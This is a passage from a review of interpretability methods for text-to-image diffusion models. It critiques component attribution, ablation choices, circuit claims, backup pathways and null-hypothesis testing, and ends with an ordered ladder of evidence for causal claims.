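The gradient measures how much DAO's preference would change if the component's output changed slightly. If a component outputs (3, 1) in one run and (1, 0) in the other, and the gradient is (0.2, −0.1), the score is 2 × 0.2 − 1 × 0.1 = 0.3. One backward pass gives the gradients for all the components, which avoids 1,375 separate swaps. The researchers average the gradient over 32 points between the two inputs, because the gradient at a single point can give a wrong estimate when the effect is not linear.

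The scores amount to an attribution map over components, and step 4 tests the map's prediction. A language model judged whether the new picture had the swapped-in attribute. The table gives the success rates, averaged over five attributes.

| Components chosen by | 4 swapped | 8 swapped | 16 swapped | 32 swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.075 | 0.087 | 0.087 | 0.125 |
| Scores from a vision-language model | 0.325 | 0.388 | 0.588 | 0.600 |
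| Scores from DAO | 0.562 | 0.650 | 0.812 | 0.863 |

The vision-language model received the clean image implied at step 6, not the activations. Every rate in the table matches a multiple of 1/80 after rounding, which suggests 16 pairs of prompts for each attribute. If so, DAO's choice of 32 components succeeded in 69 cases, against 48 for the vision-language model and 10 for chance. These gaps are too large to be sampling error.

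This is good evidence that the chosen components are sufficient to change the attribute, but it doesn't show that they are necessary, since other components might also be able to change it. The reverse test would swap everything except the top 32 and check whether the door kept its colour.

It is also unclear how specific the components are to each attribute. Early MLPs, especially the one in the first block, scored high for every attribute. Swapping them may carry over much of the other picture, including the door's colour. Random components are a lenient baseline if most of them write little into the image. A stricter baseline would use random components whose outputs differ between the two runs as much as those of the selected components. The researchers acknowledge that they trained DAO with one random seed, for one image model, and that they haven't checked the judge against human judgments.

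### A circuit study that claims too much

Roy (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Diffusion Models*, describes "circuits", groups of components that supposedly perform a particular job, in a model with 262 million parameters. The model generates faces of 64 by 64 pixels. Roy removed one group of layers at a time and measured how much the model's mean squared error rose:

| Layers removed | Error | Increase |
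|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0246 | – |
| Early encoder | 0.0304 | 23.5% |
| Late decoder | 0.0546 | 121.9% |
| Middle | 0.0624 | 153.8% |

(The abstract gives a range of 25.6% to 128.3%, which doesn't match.)

These interventions show that the network depends on its middle layers to denoise well. But Roy also assigns functions such as edge detection, texture analysis and semantic integration to individual heads. Roy bases these labels on how concentrated each head's attention is, and concedes that testing them would require removing single heads. Removing a head that detects edges should damage edges more than textures, and a rise in total error can't show whether it does.

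In the abstract of the first version, from June 2025, Roy claimed "causal evidence for identified circuit functions". The later abstract has "interventional evidence" instead, but the problem is the word "functions". The study's other main claim is that photographs of faces require more complex circuits than synthetic faces. Over five training runs, the complexity ratio was 1.01, with a 95% interval from 0.90 to 1.10, so the data are compatible with no difference.

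### The same block, removed in different ways

Removing a component raises the same problem as masking a region, because later layers still need a value from it. Suppose a component outputs 5 for a horse and 2 for a dog. Later layers draw an animal if the value is above 1 and a horse if it is above 4. Here are three ways to "remove" the component from a run that draws a horse:

| Replacement | Value | Picture | Likely conclusion |
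|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | No animal | The model needs the component to draw an animal |
| Average over horse and dog prompts | 3.5 | An animal, but not a horse | The model needs it to draw a horse rather than a dog |
| Output from another horse prompt | 5 | A horse | The component doesn't matter |

Each conclusion is correct for its own contrast. Replacing an output with an average removes only the information that varies among the prompts used to compute the average, so the choice of prompts determines what the intervention tests.

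*Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models* (2026) covers three further interventions, which suppress tokens that attract a large share of attention. Applying a penalty of 10 to a token's score before the softmax reduces its weight to almost zero and shifts attention to other tokens. Replacing the token's value vector leaves the attention weights unchanged but alters what the token contributes to the head's output. Switching off the whole head also removes what the other tokens contribute through that head.

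Wu and Summa (2026), in *Where to Look Is Not How to Fix*, show how much this choice can matter. They study unusual combinations such as "a blue pizza" and measure the share of pixels in the object's area that have the requested colour. The table gives the average change in that share over 52 prompts when they alter the cross-attention of one block.

| Change | SDXL, deep encoder | SDXL, decoder | SD 1.5, deep encoder | SD 1.5, decoder |
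|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthen attention to the colour word | −0.0013 | +0.0061 | +0.0021 | +0.0084 |
| Remove attention to the colour word | −0.0011 | −0.0002 | −0.0029 | −0.0031 |
| Flatten all attention | +0.0054 | −0.1338 | +0.0577 | +0.0207 |

In the SDXL decoder block, flattening all the attention lowers the share by 13 percentage points, but removing only the attention to the colour word has no detectable effect. Whether cross-attention in this block is necessary for the colour therefore depends on how one removes the attention. Perhaps other tokens also carry the colour, or other blocks supply it.

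Wu and Summa's title refers to another finding. They measured how much of the attention to an attribute word, such as a colour, fell on the object. The deep encoder showed the largest increase in this share for common combinations over unusual ones, but strengthening attention there had no detectable effect. The largest average gains came from the decoder. If that holds, a map could be clearest where changes have little effect. In SDXL, however, the decoder block showed a larger difference in the opposite direction (−0.0118, against +0.0039 in the deep encoder), so the deep encoder wasn't clearly the better place to look. The gains are also tiny. For SDXL, the decoder's p-value is 0.0168, and correcting for the five blocks tested raises it to 0.084. Of the twelve changes in the table, only the −0.1338 remains significant after such a correction.

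Attention maps can also match the results of an intervention. When Görgün and colleagues switched prompts partway through generation, the new concept's attention map was often clearer at the steps where switching usually worked, although they judged this from only a few examples.

### The choice of measure

Prakash, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *DreamReader*, offer a toolkit for scaling, zeroing or corrupting a component and then comparing the pictures by CLIP, LPIPS or SSIM. One of their examples shows why the choice of measure matters. They trained a small edit that adds spectacles to pictures from SDXL-Turbo. For "A photo of Jack Sparrow", the edit worked best in the decoder blocks, while for "A photo of Simba" it succeeded in the encoder blocks. The successful Jack Sparrow picture had a CLIP score of 0.246, against 0.321 for the unedited one. The score compares the picture with a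 prompt that doesn't mention spectacles, so by this measure the edit that worked best looks the most damaging.

Research on language models provides the most direct evidence that these choices affect conclusions. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, examine how researchers test a proposed circuit. The usual test removes everything outside the circuit and checks whether the model still does its task. The best-known example concerns GPT-2 and sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", which should continue with "Mary". The score is

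(preference for the right name after removal / preference in the full model) × 100

If the full model's output favors "Mary" by 3 units and the circuit's output alone favors it by 2.4, the circuit scores 80%. A circuit whose output favored "Mary" by 3.6 would score 120%, so a high score doesn't always mean that the circuit behaves like the full model.

Miller and colleagues list six choices behind any such score, including the replacement value, the token positions, and whether to cut a component's entire output or only its connection to one later component. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two made the same six choices. The study that found the GPT-2 circuit described it as a set of connections but tested it by removing whole components. Scores were highly sensitive to seemingly minor changes in method, and researchers can also choose the output measure. Miller and colleagues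 conclude that published scores reflect the researchers' methods as well as the circuits.

### When a backup hides the cause

Even a well-specified removal can miss a cause if another component takes over. Suppose components A and B can both make the model draw a horse:

| How the components work | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both | Transplant only A into a dog run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either one is enough | Horse stays | Horse stays | Horse disappears | Horse appears |
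| The model needs both | Horse disappears | Horse disappears | Horse disappears | Dog stays |

In the first row, removing one component at a time would suggest that neither matters, while a transplant shows that A does. In the second row, A's effect shows up under removal but not under a transplant. A researcher who runs only one of the two tests can therefore overlook a real cause. Removing components in pairs would help, but 1,375 components form 944,625 pairs to test.

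*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper, describes such backups as a general problem for causal methods. When any one of several pathways can produce a behaviour, several incompatible explanations can fit the same experiments. The paper cites work from 2025 in which the circuits identified changed with minor experimental choices, and in which exhaustive searches of toy models found many incompatible explanations, even for random networks.

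### A null hypothesis for explanations

The salmon in the title comes from a 2009 experiment. Researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found brain regions whose activity seemed to predict the emotions shown. They had tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. The position paper includes a similar demonstration using a language model with random weights. Across 300 film reviews, some of the model's activations correlated "significantly" with whether a review was positive.

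Likewise, testing 1,375 components of an image generator separately at the usual 5% threshold would produce about 69 false discoveries even if no component had any effect.

The paper proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, reporting its uncertainty, and testing it against an explicit null hypothesis, which is a version of the system without the claimed mechanism. This could be a network with randomized weights, a network with a single randomized block, or a partly trained copy of the model, and each rules out a different alternative. For swaps and steering, a natural null hypothesis is that any equally large set of components would work as well. Random sets succeeded 12.5% of the time in the swapping experiment and 51% in the presidents experiment, so the same success rate would mean very different things in the two studies.

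Testing against a null hypothesis also has limits, because a method can outperform a random network and still give the wrong one of two explanations that fit equally well.

### Tests with known answers

The most direct way to test a mapping method is to use it on a model whose decisions have a known cause, such as the classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues trained to rely on snow.

*SPARE* (2026) comes close to such a test for a diffusion model. The researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion to draw a truck in response to "gas pump", then compared the attention maps for "gas pump" before and after. They used the maps to check the edit, which assumes that the maps are right. One could instead confirm the edit from the finished pictures, then test whether a map for the truck ranks "gas pump" above the other words.

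Maps of image regions can be tested without any training, by adding one rule to the sampler of a working generator. At an early step, the sampler averages the values in the top-left corner of the latent. If the average is above zero, it finishes the picture with the prompt "a horse in a meadow", and otherwise with "a dog in a meadow". As long as the step is early enough for the new prompt to take effect, the corner determines whether each seed produces a horse or a dog, although this can't be seen in the finished picture.

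A masking map whose target is the animal in the finished picture should rank the corner first. A map that outlines the horse fails, even if it looks convincing. A map of the noise estimate at that step can't pass, because the rule takes effect only later. It is fair to count this as a failure if the map was presented as an explanation of the animal.

Passing a test with a planted cause shows that a method can find a cause confined to one place and acting through a simple rule. Real choices may depend on many parts of the latent at once, so planted causes should also include combinations, such as a rule that compares two corners, and backups that produce the same result when the main cause is removed.

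### What each kind of evidence permits one to claim

The following list orders the evidence from weakest to strongest. Each claim applies only to the model, decision and denoising steps that the researchers tested.

1. The map looks right or matches an object's outline. One may claim that it is plausible, or that it locates objects.
2. The map changes when the weights are randomized, and it differs from an edge detector's output. One may claim that it depends on what the network learned.
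3. The map beats shuffled versions of itself on deletion and insertion. One may claim that its ranking predicts which regions matter under that replacement value and that similarity function.
4. The ranking survives other reasonable segmentations, replacements and similarity functions. One may claim that it isn't a product of those choices.
5. The method finds the cause in models where the cause is known. One may claim that it can detect causes of that kind, which makes it more credible elsewhere.
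6. Removing the part that the map ranks first destroys the named outcome, and removing comparable parts doesn't. One may claim that the part was necessary in those pictures, given the replacement. Roy's experiment supports a claim of this kind about denoising in general, but not about edges or textures.
7. Transplanting the part into another run produces the outcome there, and transplanting comparable parts doesn't. One may claim that the part was sufficient in that setting. The component swaps between two pictures reach this level.
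8. The map correctly predicts the results of new interventions on new seeds and prompts, and the researchers recorded the predictions beforehand. About half of the predictions should be that nothing will change, so that a map can't succeed merely because every edit disturbs the picture. With 20 such predictions, guessing would get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time. One may then claim that the map describes what the model relied on for that decision, within the range of changes tested.
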